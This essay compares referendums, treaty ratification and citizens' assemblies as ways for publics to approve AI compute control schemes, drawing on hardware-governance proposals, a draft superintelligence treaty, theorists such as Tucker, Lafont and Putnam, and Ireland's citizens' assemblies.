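# Referendums, treaty ratification and citizens' assemblies as ways to approve AI governance institutions

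## What a compute control scheme is, and three ways a public can approve one

A compute control scheme requires large uses of AI chips to have permission from a designated body, or gives that body the power to stop them. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. During training, the chips process vast amounts of data and adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Researchers who fear the consequences of very capable AI have proposed controlling training so that governments can slow or halt development. The international proposals are still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and they rely on chip features that do not yet exist at the standard governance would need.

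Governments that built a compute control scheme would give an official, a council or a group of states considerable power over a large industry and its customers. A public can approve such a scheme in three ways. In a referendum, the whole electorate votes on a stated question. In ratification, a state binds itself to a treaty, usually after its legislature has approved the text. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lot to resemble the population hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Which of these produces lasting approval depends partly on the scheme's design, and the published designs differ.

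### Why chips are a point of control

Chips are easier to control than algorithms, which can be emailed across borders. Chips are physical and costly, and a small number of firms make the advanced ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) identifies three points where governments could intervene: when chips are made, when they are distributed, and when users gain access to them. The paper also favours regulating compute because it can be measured before a model exists, whereas tests of a model's dangerous abilities miss failures that nobody thought to test for. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single arithmetic step. The paper cites an estimate that the compute used for top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years.

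Large stocks of chips are also hard to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. Sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

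Compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's ability, because better algorithms achieve more with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a developer who stays within a fixed limit could, after three years, match a model that would take 27 times the limit today. Someone must therefore have the authority to change the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to do so quickly, citing the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its thresholds without full approval from the Parliament. This complicates any form of public consent, because voters can approve a limit but someone else will decide which limit is in force some years later.

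### Rules built into the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions pass. The guarantee processor can certify a fact about a computation, such as that a model took less than a stated amount of training, without revealing the rest. It can also enforce rules, for instance by blocking training runs above a certain size. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the chip's secret keys and can, if its makers choose, disable the chip for good. The power to set the rules could lie with the chip's owner or, at the other extreme, with a quorum of states.

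*Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) works out the version in which states hold that power. Each of a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, has a cryptographic key. The chips accept a new set of rules only if every approver has signed it. Each update expires, after three months in the paper's example, and a chip without a valid update locks down. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can sign an extension of the old ones. Each approver is thus a keyholder, meaning a state, official or body whose consent the scheme requires before a rule changes or a restricted use goes ahead.

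Suppose three states are the approvers, and on 1 January they sign an update that lasts until the end of March. In February one of their governments loses a referendum on the scheme, or an election fought over it, and stops signing. What happens next depends on a choice that engineers and diplomats made long before.

| Approvers still signing | All must sign, no extension | All must sign, majority may extend | Any two of three may change the rules |
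|---|---|---|---|
| Three | New rules can pass | New rules can pass | New rules can pass |
| Two | Chips lock at expiry | Old rules continue unchanged | New rules pass and apply to the third state's chips |
| One | Chips lock at expiry | Chips lock at expiry | Chips lock at expiry |

The middle column shows the basic design. At the end of March the two remaining approvers extend the old rules to June, and they can do so again then. Chip owners in the third state must install the extension or their chips will lock. The voters there have blocked every future change, including any loosening they may have wanted, but have not repealed the existing rules. Their state could leave gradually by making chips without the mechanism, but only if it has the industry to make them. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

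Without the extension, one electorate's refusal would shut down every chip under the scheme, wherever it was. Aarne and Petrie included the extension so that one approver could not hold everyone else hostage. They admit that it only partly solves the problem, because with three approvers, two can still refuse to extend and make demands of the third. They also consider the opposite view, that a veto over the whole industry is desirable because developing such a technology should require the consent of all major stakeholders.

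The last column is a "k-of-n" vote, in which any k of the n votes suffice. A state can block a rule by itself only if it holds more than n − k votes. In a two-of-three system with one vote each, no state does, so no state can cause a freeze alone, but none can protect itself with a veto either. Aarne and Petrie worry that a coalition could then pass a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one rival, and they expect major states to insist on a veto for that reason.

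In principle, an expired chip could fall back to a baseline ruleset instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare this ruleset, which would always permit small computations, to a bill of rights. Ordinary users would notice the expiry less, and a state that disliked a new rule could keep using its chips under the baseline. Aarne and Petrie concede that this would be very hard to build into early versions, and that major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

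In all of these variants, the chip checks a signature but cannot check whether the public behind it still agrees. The design strongly entrenches decisions, meaning that it makes them harder to reverse than an ordinary law, and it does so equally for popular and unpopular rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that participating states write limits on the system's use into national laws or constitutions, which would give domestic publics some control over their own keyholder.

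Whether states would stay in is a separate matter, and Aarne and Petrie examine it with a simple model of two rivals. Set the value of staying in the agreement at 1. Let W be the value of winning an unrestrained AI race, d the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and p the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Staying is the better choice as long as

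W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, which they find reasonable, p must stay below 0.74. The model treats each state as a single actor, so it leaves out public opinion, but one can add it by assuming that a hostile electorate lowers the value of staying. If that value drops from 1 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the ceiling on p drops to 0.59. The 0.8 is invented, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. A government that loses support at home is tempted to defect at odds it would otherwise refuse.

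Aarne and Petrie judge that an agreement based only on verification, where chips report and governments retaliate against cheating, would probably be more stable than one with built-in rules, because the other side could respond at once. It would also give governments no new power to restrict chips directly, so the public would have less to object to.

### An agreement run by two governments

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies on inspectors and law. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the draft's purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction from artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Scher and colleagues believe nobody knows how to make such a system safe. They accept that their plan would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry,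 end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but argue that the present race carries greater risks on each count that matters. A reader who doubts their premise will see little reason to accept these drawbacks.

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller ones need none. The upper limit is slightly below the compute that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had already used to train its V3 model. Before a run in the middle band starts, the developer's state must report it and provide the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run on site and in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse, even when the developer is from the other country.

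Article V requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a facility that the authorities know about and can inspect, though they may still own the chips. Other articles restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. People who approved the agreement would also be approving Article XII, which allows member states, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities that pursue superintelligence, and commits the other members not to treat such an attack as a provocation.

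An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, governs the scheme by consensus. A technical body runs the scheme from day to day, and each Council member can veto its decisions. The head of that body, the Director-General, can change the compute thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

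The agreement's fifteen articles do not set the conditions for its entry into force. They mention that date only to set deadlines, with members registering their chip clusters within 120 days and a review conference following after three years. Negotiators would still have to decide how many states must join and how each should obtain the consent of its public or legislature. Under Article XIV, amendments require only the consensus of the Council. Other members may recommend changes, but the Council need not adopt them. A parliament in Brazil or Norway that approved the text would therefore also be approving any amendments Washington and Beijing later agreed on.

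Under Article XV, a state that wants to withdraw must give twelve months' notice and find that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must move its covered chips and chip-making equipment to a place under Council-approved control, or permanently disable them. If it pursues superintelligence after leaving, it can still be attacked under Article XII. Scher and colleagues defend these severe terms by citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. An electorate could vote to leave, but its country would lose its large data centres.

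Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their plan does not exist, and they offer their draft as a starting point. They cite a late-2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for prohibiting superintelligence until science could make it safe and the public strongly supported it. But their draft contains no procedure for finding out what the public wants.

### How the three routes vary

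A referendum may be binding, which obliges the government to act on the result, or advisory, which leaves the legislature free to ignore it. A citizens' assembly is almost always advisory, and its influence depends on what the government that convened it has promised to do with its recommendations. Legislative approval normally permits the executive to ratify a treaty but does not oblige it to. Signature, which comes earlier, usually creates no duty to carry the treaty out. Of the international AI instruments listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), only the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is binding. It binds only those that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) counts 18 countries and the EU as signatories and describes ratification as still to come.

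Approval thresholds also differ. A referendum may need a bare majority, a minimum turnout, or a majority in most regions as well as overall. Legislatures may require more than half of the votes or a larger share, and assemblies set their own rule for adopting a recommendation. An international scheme also needs enough states to join. Both designs above depend on particular states, and no world electorate could overrule a refusal in one of them, so that refusal could defeat the scheme however large the majorities elsewhere.

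Much also depends on who sets the question. Governments or legislatures usually write referendum questions, though in some countries citizens can force a vote by petition. Negotiators fix the text of a treaty, and the legislature can usually only approve or reject it, sometimes with reservations. For an assembly, the convening authority chooses the topic and the organisers choose which experts the members hear. The draft by Scher and colleagues could be put to the public as "Should large AI training runs need a permit?" or as "Should Chinese and American inspectors jointly license AI training in this country?", and the answers would probably differ.

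Finally, the routes differ in what people approve. This may be a principle (large uses of chips should need permission), a text (these fifteen articles) or the officeholders who will apply it. Assemblies are suited to principles, legislatures usually vote on texts, and a referendum can do either. Approval of officeholders normally comes through elections, but neither design has the public elect them directly. The Council appoints the Director-General, and in the hardware scheme the approvers are states, with whoever is in office at the time signing for them. Because the rules may change every three months, an approved text could soon be out of date. The routes can be combined, for example when an assembly drafts a question that then goes to a national vote.

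### How to tell whether approval has worked

Four outcomes matter for the comparison, and each leaves traces that an outsider can look for.

Acceptance is people's willingness to comply with a decision and let it stand, even if they opposed it. Someone can vote against a scheme and still accept it, so a survey asking the losing side whether the result should stand is better evidence of acceptance than the size of the winning majority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly defines legitimacy as "an audience-side judgment that power is exercised rightfully", so officials cannot establish it by describing their own procedures. Companies' conduct is also evidence of acceptance, including whether they register their clusters on time and how many undeclared chips turn up. Conduct is weaker evidence under the hardware scheme, where a company complies because the chip will not run otherwise.

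Durability is how long an approved institution keeps its powers before a government repeals, abandons or hollows it out. A clause on duration is a poor guide to how long that will be. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was of unlimited duration, but the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations. Formal ends are easy to date, but hollowing out takes more judgement to identify. A threshold might rise until no real project exceeds it, exemptions might multiply, or the approvers might extend the same old rules for years because one of them will no longer sign anything else. That last scheme would count as a success if judged only by how long it lasted, although one of its publics had withdrawn its consent.

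Backlash is organised opposition provoked by the institution or by the way it won approval. It includes lawsuits, petitions for a repeal vote and parties that campaign on withdrawal. Opposition that was just as strong before the vote cannot be an effect of it. The content of a complaint also helps show whether the approval route provoked it. Opponents who say the question was rigged are objecting to the route, while those who say the compute limit is too low would probably have objected under any route.

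Capture happens when an interest gains control of the approval process or institution that was meant to restrain it. During approval, one can look at who wrote the question, who paid for the campaign and who picked the experts. Afterwards, one can look at the pattern of decisions, such as whether inspectors refuse a rival's training runs more often than their own country's, or which firms obtain exemptions. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China, the two governments with most to gain from AI, also run the body that restrains it. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of where power lies. Outsiders would struggle to check the results, because the draft protects commercial and state secrets and channels most information to the two governments and the technical body.

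## Arguments about whether approval should bind those who lose

People who opposed a compute control scheme would still have to live under it. Their employer might need a permit, or its chips might stop working because a foreign government had withheld a signature. They could reasonably ask why other people's approval should bind them. People who wanted a scheme and lost could likewise ask why they should have to live without one. Political theorists have several answers, and each supports a different route to approval. Most of these answers come from debates about central banks and constitutions, and they are harder to apply to AI.

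### Handing power to officials nobody elected

Voters put up with governments they dislike partly because they can remove them at the next election. They cannot remove a regulator that way. Paul Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, considers when a legislature may give power to such a body all the same. Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues roughly as follows:

1. Some policies work only if people believe the government will stick to them. Politicians struggle to convince anyone, because dropping the policy may win them votes.
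2. Officials with secure jobs and budgets can keep the promise, provided that their professional reputation depends on meeting the goal.
3. The public must be able to see whether they are meeting it. The legislature should therefore debate the goal in public and state it clearly enough for outsiders to monitor.
4. The legislature keeps the power to maintain, amend or repeal the arrangement.

People who disliked a goal have a reason to comply if their representatives chose it openly and can take back the power they granted.

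In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker gives expertise a limited role in the case for delegation, because an expert body could simply publish advice and leave the decisions to politicians. He would delegate only for purposes on which the public broadly agrees, and he excludes big choices about distribution or basic values. Financial stability can meet this test because hardly anyone wants more financial crises. He doubts that environmental policy can, because the public is too divided over it.

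A compute control scheme certainly involves a commitment problem. A government may want every country to slow down next year and still be tempted to let its own developers race ahead this year. But people disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and whoever decides which firms and countries may train large models is distributing a great deal of money and power. By Tucker's standards, a legislature could probably delegate inspecting data centres and counting chips, but it should itself decide how much useful AI the country will give up.

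The published designs also break some of Tucker's rules on how to delegate. He wants a committee to decide by one person, one vote, which disperses power and brings disagreements into the open. In the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, each Council member has a veto, and one official can change the limits alone for thirty days. Tucker also criticises bank supervision as a "trust us" regime. Supervisors insist that they cannot publish the state of a bank, so the legislature cannot judge their work until a bank fails. Inspectors of secret training runs would be in the same position, and a failure there could be much worse.

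The most serious objection is that no legislature can do what step 3 requires for a technology that changes within months. Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) argues that government policy is falling further behind AI development, and that lawmakers should focus more on outcomes and less on the attributes of particular models. A limit on FLOPs is easy to monitor, but it concerns an attribute and is out of date within a few years. A goal such as "prevent catastrophic misuse" would last, but nobody could tell from year to year whether the body was achieving it. Tucker complains of the same vagueness in American law, for example in the requirement that the Environmental Protection Agency protect health with an "adequate margin of safety".

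Tucker would settle in advance who may extend the body's powers when unforeseen events occur. Elected politicians might grant a temporary extension, and officials should consult them before using existing powers in ways that nobody had contemplated. Baltensperger (2019), in *Tucker, Paul*, a review of the book, sees an awkward tension between systematic policy and flexibility in a crisis. A central bank may face such an event once in a decade. If a compute authority faces one every few months, the emergency procedure becomes routine, and politicians are again making the decisions they had meant to delegate. This is a strong argument against delegating the choice of a limit for years at a time, but a much weaker one against delegating inspection, because the inspectors' task stays the same as models improve.

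### A direct vote

A treaty that lets foreign inspectors veto a country's training runs goes further than a law that sets up a regulator, and some theorists hold that a legislature has no right to approve such a treaty alone. *Referendums as Representative Democracy* (Trueblood, 2024) traces this argument to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that a legislature has its power on loan from the people and therefore may not pass it to anyone else. In the modern version explained by the British constitutional scholar Vernon Bogdanor, voters entrust members of parliament with making laws but "give them no authority to transfer this power", and only a referendum can supply that authority.

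This argument assumes that joining the scheme really transfers law-making power, and that a vote by the electorate counts as an act of the people as a whole. The first assumption would hold for chips that obey only the rules several states have signed, because no parliament could undo that arrangement by passing a law, but not for a national licensing office that parliament could abolish next year. If both assumptions hold, those who lose the vote are bound because they are part of the people that made the decision.

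Jeffrey Lenowitz, a political theorist at Brandeis University, disputes the second premise, arguing that people cannot author a text they do not understand. *Condorcet Jury Theorem and Popular Consent* (2021), a critical review, quotes his requirement that voters make a "meaningful choice", which means they must be able to evaluate the proposal and apply their own values, beliefs and interests to it. Lenowitz gathers evidence that many voters cannot do this. He is writing about constitutions, but a text about floating-point operations and cryptographic signatures would presumably be even harder for voters to evaluate.

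According to New Books Network, Jeffrey A. Lenowitz's 2022 book *Constitutional Ratification Without Reason* also examines two other justifications, that ratification helps to represent people while a constitution is being made and that it helps to make the constitution legitimate. He finds both inadequate and concludes that experts should stop recommending ratification by default. His conclusion covers votes by legislatures as well as referendums, but it concerns general justifications, so a reason specific to one case could still hold.

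The critical review replies that Lenowitz moves without warning from what voters can do together to what each can do alone. It relies on a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, which shows that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and all judge independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. The review compares 55 well-informed people who are each right 95% of the time with 1,000,001 voters who are each right 50.5% of the time. Both majorities would almost never be wrong, but the larger group's chance of error is about fifty times smaller.

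If each voter is right only 49.5% of the time, this result reverses, and the million are almost certain to choose wrongly. Voters who see the same advertisements also do not judge independently, and adding voters does not cancel an error that most of them share. The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer. A large majority is therefore some evidence of a mistake to someone who misjudged the facts, but not to someone who understood them and cares more about open research than about the risk.

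Trueblood defends referendums on other grounds. She argues that no decision belongs to voters alone, since voters can only choose and representatives still have to act on the choice. She sees good reason to hold a referendum when, for example, a question is divisive, arises between elections or will be hard to reverse once decided. She recommends supermajorities, and she wants referendums to approve constitutional changes rather than initiate them. In her view, a referendum succeeds only if it helps to address the disagreement and gives those who oppose the result a reason to accept it.

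Northern Ireland offers some support for holding the vote after a settlement has been negotiated. In Oliver and Tierney's *Book Review/Response* (2014), Stephen Tierney, who defends referendums for constitutional decisions and little else, notes that the 1973 referendum took the place of a settlement and failed. The 1998 referendum followed a negotiated agreement between the communities, and he regards it as a considerable success. Ron Levy, who studies referendums in societies at or near war, thinks a popular vote may help protect a settlement against later breach, but he finds that such votes have been inconsistently useful in practice and blames careless design.

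The best argument for a referendum on compute control is that a rule built into chips is hard to undo, and its opponents could not simply wait for the next election to reverse it. People on every side can see this, whereas Locke's argument depends on a contested theory of where political power comes from.

### Selection by lot

A citizens' assembly deals with voters' ignorance by giving a few people time to learn. *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory* (Lafont 2017) explains the appeal of this approach before criticising it. Random selection produces a group that mirrors the population, and balanced information and discussion then filter the members' first opinions. The result should be what the whole population would think if everyone had the same opportunity. Opponents of a recommendation would then have some reason to respect it, because people like them heard the arguments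 and came to that view.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, is a leading designer of citizens' assemblies, and her earlier work defends democracy partly by arguing that diverse groups reason well. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes a worldwide consultation in three tiers. In the first, the AI systems that hundreds of millions of people already talk to would ask them what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the systems would turn the answers into an interim draft, and the results could be broken out by region to show where people disagree. In the second tier, people would deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators, and improve the draft.

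The third tier would combine local and national citizens' assemblies with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore would have preferred to start with in-person meetings, but she fears AI is moving too fast. Under her plan, the early draft would be provisional until the slower tiers finished their work.

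Landemore concedes that a draft based on a large but unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She compares it to early constitutions, which men wrote for men and later generations corrected. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with the World Values Survey and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Capture is a more awkward problem, because the companies that any scheme would regulate would also run its first tier, and some have already run small consultations of their own. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not own the process, but the assembly would be amending a text that grew out of a draft the companies' systems had written.

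Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, is concerned about the citizens who are not members of an assembly. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020), she says that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the decisions to match those they would make themselves after informed reflection. A voter who knows nothing about chips does not defer blindly when she supports a party whose values she shares, because she can expect it to decide roughly as she would. She has no such grounds for trusting the majority of a random sample, whose views often change as its members learn. Lafont does not think a right to withdraw consent later solves the problem. Citizens who authorised a dictator would not live in a democracy just because they could revoke the decision one day.

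She also argues that the mirror and the filter support different conclusions about who should decide. If an assembly should decide because it is better informed, a panel of experts or an assembly that included foreigners might have a stronger claim. Resembling the public doesn't show that an assembly's decisions are good, and a case based on resemblance becomes an ordinary argument for majority rule.

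One reply to Lafont is that some citizens who take no part in an assembly can still trust its recommendations, depending on the issue and the strength of their own views, according to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Democracy without Shortcuts*. Another is that her objection also applies to other ways of making decisions. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy* notes that she also objects to blind deference to experts and to majorities, so Tucker's regulators and the winners of a referendum face the same objection. She does allow that citizens may knowingly defer to majorities if they believe majority rule will give them what they want more often than any other rule, but people who expect to be outvoted every time cannot believe this.

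Landemore's proposal escapes much of the objection because no court could enforce its result, so nobody would have to defer to it. She compares the final text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite. A compute control scheme does need compliance, though, and Landemore herself suggests that states which refuse to take part could lose preferential access to chips. The referendums in her third tier could supply the authority such a scheme needs. But Lafont points out that if voters never hear the assembly's reasons, they will vote on their uninformed first opinions, and the benefit of the deliberation is lost. When a national vote follows an assembly, as has happened in Ireland, it therefore matters a great deal how much voters know about the assembly's work.

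### Bargaining abroad with a vote at home

Governments also have to agree on any international scheme, and each country's approval rule affects what its negotiators can obtain. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Putnam described this connection as a game on two levels. At the first level, negotiators bargain with one another. At the second, each needs approval at home for the text, which people there can only accept or reject. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this approval a "win-set". Negotiators can reach a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

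Suppose two governments are negotiating the size above which a training run needs a permit, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The legislature of country A worries about safety and will accept any limit up to 10. Country B has a large AI industry, and a simple majority of its legislature will accept any limit of 2 or more. They can settle anywhere between 2 and 10. Now suppose B's constitution requires a two-thirds majority, which only a limit of 8 or more can win. A prefers a limit of 8 to no limit, so it gives way, and B's negotiators gain from facing a harder vote at home. If B must instead hold a referendum that only a limit of 12 or more could win, no deal is possible.

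A negotiator may therefore welcome a demanding approval rule, or exaggerate how demanding it is. Negotiators can also offer compensation to widen the range of agreements the other side could get approved at home. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, when a government breaks an agreement because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, when a government signs in good faith and then fails to win approval at home. Aarne and Petrie's model of two rivals covers only voluntary defection. A rival government may be unable to tell which kind it is seeing, and in an AI race it would have reason to speed up in either case.

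None of this gives the losers much reason to accept the outcome. In the example, B's public got a looser limit, and A's public lost protection it wanted. Citizens of A could fairly complain that they voted on the text but had no say over the rule in B's constitution that shaped it.

### The odds that every public agrees

Each additional approval a scheme needs makes it less likely to pass. If five countries must all approve it and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five approve is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For 27 countries, the number in the European Union, at 90% each, it is 6%.

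| Countries that must all approve | 80% chance each | 90% chance each | 95% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 27 | 0.2% | 6% | 25% |

These figures make unanimity among states look almost hopeless because they assume that the votes are independent, meaning that one country's result has no bearing on another's. In practice, publics react to the same events. Suppose the political climate favours the scheme in four out of five possible futures, perhaps because of a recent AI accident, and each country then has a 99% chance of approving. In the remaining future the climate is hostile, and each has a 54% chance. Every country's overall chance is still 90%, but all 27 now approve 61% of the time. The jury theorem also assumes independent votes, which makes a mass electorate look almost infallible.

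A rejection in one country can also encourage opponents in the next, and a concession that wins back the first country may lose a third. Governments can avoid texts they expect to fail, and they can hold a second vote after a rejection. If each country that refuses votes again with the same 90% chance of approval, each country's chance of approving in one of the two votes is 99%, and the chance that all 27 approve rises from 6% to 76%. Negotiators can also let the scheme start without every country. If five countries each have an 80% chance of approving, the chance that at least four do is 74%. This would not help if the missing country were a keyholder that makes the chips or owns most of them.

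Requiring every country to agree protects a public that wants to stay out, but one refusal would deny people in the other 26 countries a scheme they had approved. They would have to live with the risks of unrestricted training.

### Consent that goes stale

Suppose voters approve a limit on training runs, and algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. If officials still apply the approved number three years later, they would let developers train far more capable models than voters had in mind, which supporters of the limit never agreed to. If officials instead cut the number to a twenty-seventh to keep the danger constant, they would require permits for runs that voters expected to be exempt, which opponents never agreed to. By then, the approvers for the chips that Aarne and Petrie describe would have signed about a dozen updates, perhaps without consulting any voter.

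Tucker borrows from the eighteenth-century politician and writer Edmund Burke the idea that an institution can earn legitimacy by standing the test of time. This suits a central bank, whose task of keeping prices stable changes little over twenty years. It is a weaker argument for a compute authority, whose job could change completely in that time.

Joel Colón-Ríos, a constitutional theorist quoted in *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, takes nearly the opposite view: a constitution is democratically legitimate only if it leaves the people a way to remake it. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues leaves a limited way to do so, since a state that withdraws must first give up control of its large chip clusters or disable them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a more modest "credible second look", with accessible challenges, impartial review and remedies that can correct a rule as well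 as a single decision.

Scheduled renewal is the most direct remedy. Frazier proposes that a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans select three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Developers who wanted certain federal contracts would have to adopt one of them. The selection would last two years, after which a new council could keep, amend or replace it. If advances in AI made the selection outdated sooner, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could reconvene the council and suggest amendments. Compute limits could be renewed in a similar way, although officials would have considerable influence over the result because they would decide when to reconvene the council and which amendments to suggest. J.H. Snider's *Periodic State Constitutional Referendums* (2026), reviewed in 3:16 AM's *Lucia Rubinelli, Constituent Power*, traces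 the development of scheduled votes in American states since the country's founding.

Frequent renewal weakens the commitment that justified delegation. If five states must each renew a scheme every two years, and each is 95% likely to do so each time, the scheme has a 46% chance of surviving three rounds, assuming the decisions are independent. Developers who expect it to collapse have a reason to stockpile chips and wait. But people who lost the first vote have more reason to comply if they know another is coming.

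As a compromise, the public could approve a range for the limit at the start. Officials could adjust the limit within that range as algorithms improved, but would need a new vote to go outside it. The text would also have to specify what happens if a renewal vote fails. If chips locked the day approval lapsed, voters would face great pressure to vote yes, and a large majority would be poor evidence that they accepted the scheme.

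## Citizens' assemblies that led to national votes

Ireland is the best place to check Lafont's worry that an assembly's reasons never reach the people who vote afterwards. Since 2012, three Irish bodies made up wholly or mostly of citizens chosen by lot have considered constitutional changes. Six national votes have followed on subjects they discussed, and three of the six proposals passed. In Canada, Iceland and France, similar processes broke down before the main proposal became law.

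In Ireland, only the electorate can amend the constitution. The *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024), by the electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, describes how a bill starts in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, passes both houses, and then goes to a referendum decided by a simple majority of those who vote. A citizens' assembly has no formal role in this process. Ministers receive its recommendations, then decide the wording and whether and when to call a vote, so the text put to voters may differ considerably from what the assembly proposed.

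### Same-sex marriage and the age of presidents

The Convention on the Constitution met between January 2013 and February 2014. It had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chairman. A polling company drew the citizens at random, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, and the political parties picked the politicians. Parliament set eight topics and the members added two, according to the website of the Citizens' Assembly, the Convention's successor. The government promised to answer each recommendation in parliament but did not promise to adopt any.

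Members of Ireland's Constitutional Convention recommended opening marriage to same-sex couples. Parliament had also asked them about cutting the president's term to five years. They advised against that but proposed letting younger people stand for the office, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Convention Reports & Recommendations*. The government drafted an amendment for each proposal and held both referendums on 22 May 2015.

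The marriage amendment was a single sentence permitting marriage "by two persons without distinction as to their sex". It received 1,201,607 votes for and 734,300 against, a Yes share of 62% on a turnout of 60.5% (Referendum.ie, *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015*, 2015). The other amendment would have lowered the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21. It received 520,898 votes in favour (Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage, *1937 - 2019 Referendum Results*), and 73.1% of voters rejected it. That was the largest No vote in an Irish referendum until 2024 (McMorrow, *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family and recognition*, 2024). At least 680,000 people who voted for same-sex marriage that day therefore did not vote for the Convention's other proposal.

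The same members made both proposals and the same voters decided them on the same day, so the Convention's endorsement cannot have been enough to get a proposal passed. Campaigners had worked for same-sex marriage for years, but hardly anyone campaigned to lower the minimum age for presidents.

The Convention made 38 recommendations, of which 18 needed a referendum, according to the Convention on the Constitution's *Message from the Chairman*. By the end of 2018 the government had called only three of those referendums. In the third, in October 2018, voters approved removing the offence of blasphemy from the constitution. The Convention also recommended a voting age of 16, but no referendum followed. According to the Irish Politics Forum blog, the government dealt with the last of the Convention's reports in the closing days of the parliament then sitting, "long past the agreed time".

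### Abortion

Most Irish politicians preferred to avoid the subject of abortion. In 1983, voters added a ban to the constitution, the Eighth Amendment, by 66.9% to 33.1% on a turnout of 53.7%. *The death of conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) describes that campaign as one of the most divisive in the country's history. Further referendums on abortion followed in 1992 and 2002. When a government led by Fine Gael, a centre-right party, proposed a very limited abortion law in 2013, several of the party's members of parliament resigned and founded a rival party.

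In 2016 the next government, also led by Fine Gael, handed the question to a new Citizens' Assembly made up of 99 citizens and a judge, with no politicians. A polling company recruited the citizens to match the census by sex, age, region and social class. The members spent five weekends on abortion (The Citizens' Assembly, 2023), far more than the Convention had spent on any subject. According to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, they heard from experts, from six women affected by the ban and from 17 lobby groups. In the final ballots, 87.3% rejected the Eighth Amendment, and 64% wanted abortion to be available for any reason up to twelve weeks of pregnancy.

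Some commentators said the members were out of step with the public, and opinion polls at the time seemed to support that view, as Involve's *Citizens' Assembly behind Irish abortion referendum* (2018) recounts. A committee of both houses then spent months on the report and agreed that the ban should go, but it wanted only to delete the ban, whereas the Assembly had wanted to replace it with a new provision. The government's bill followed the Assembly, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*, so in May 2018 voters saw a proposal close to the one the members had recommended eleven months before.

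Voters approved the change by about two to one, on a turnout of 64.1% (RNZ, 2024). *Thirty-sixth Amendment to the Constitution Exit Poll* (McShane, 2018) found a Yes vote of 69.4% among 3,779 voters, slightly above the official share. Respondents also placed themselves on a scale from 0 (a total ban) to 10 (abortion freely available), and only 51% chose 7 or higher. A quarter of Yes voters chose between 4 and 6, so the majority included many people with mixed feelings.

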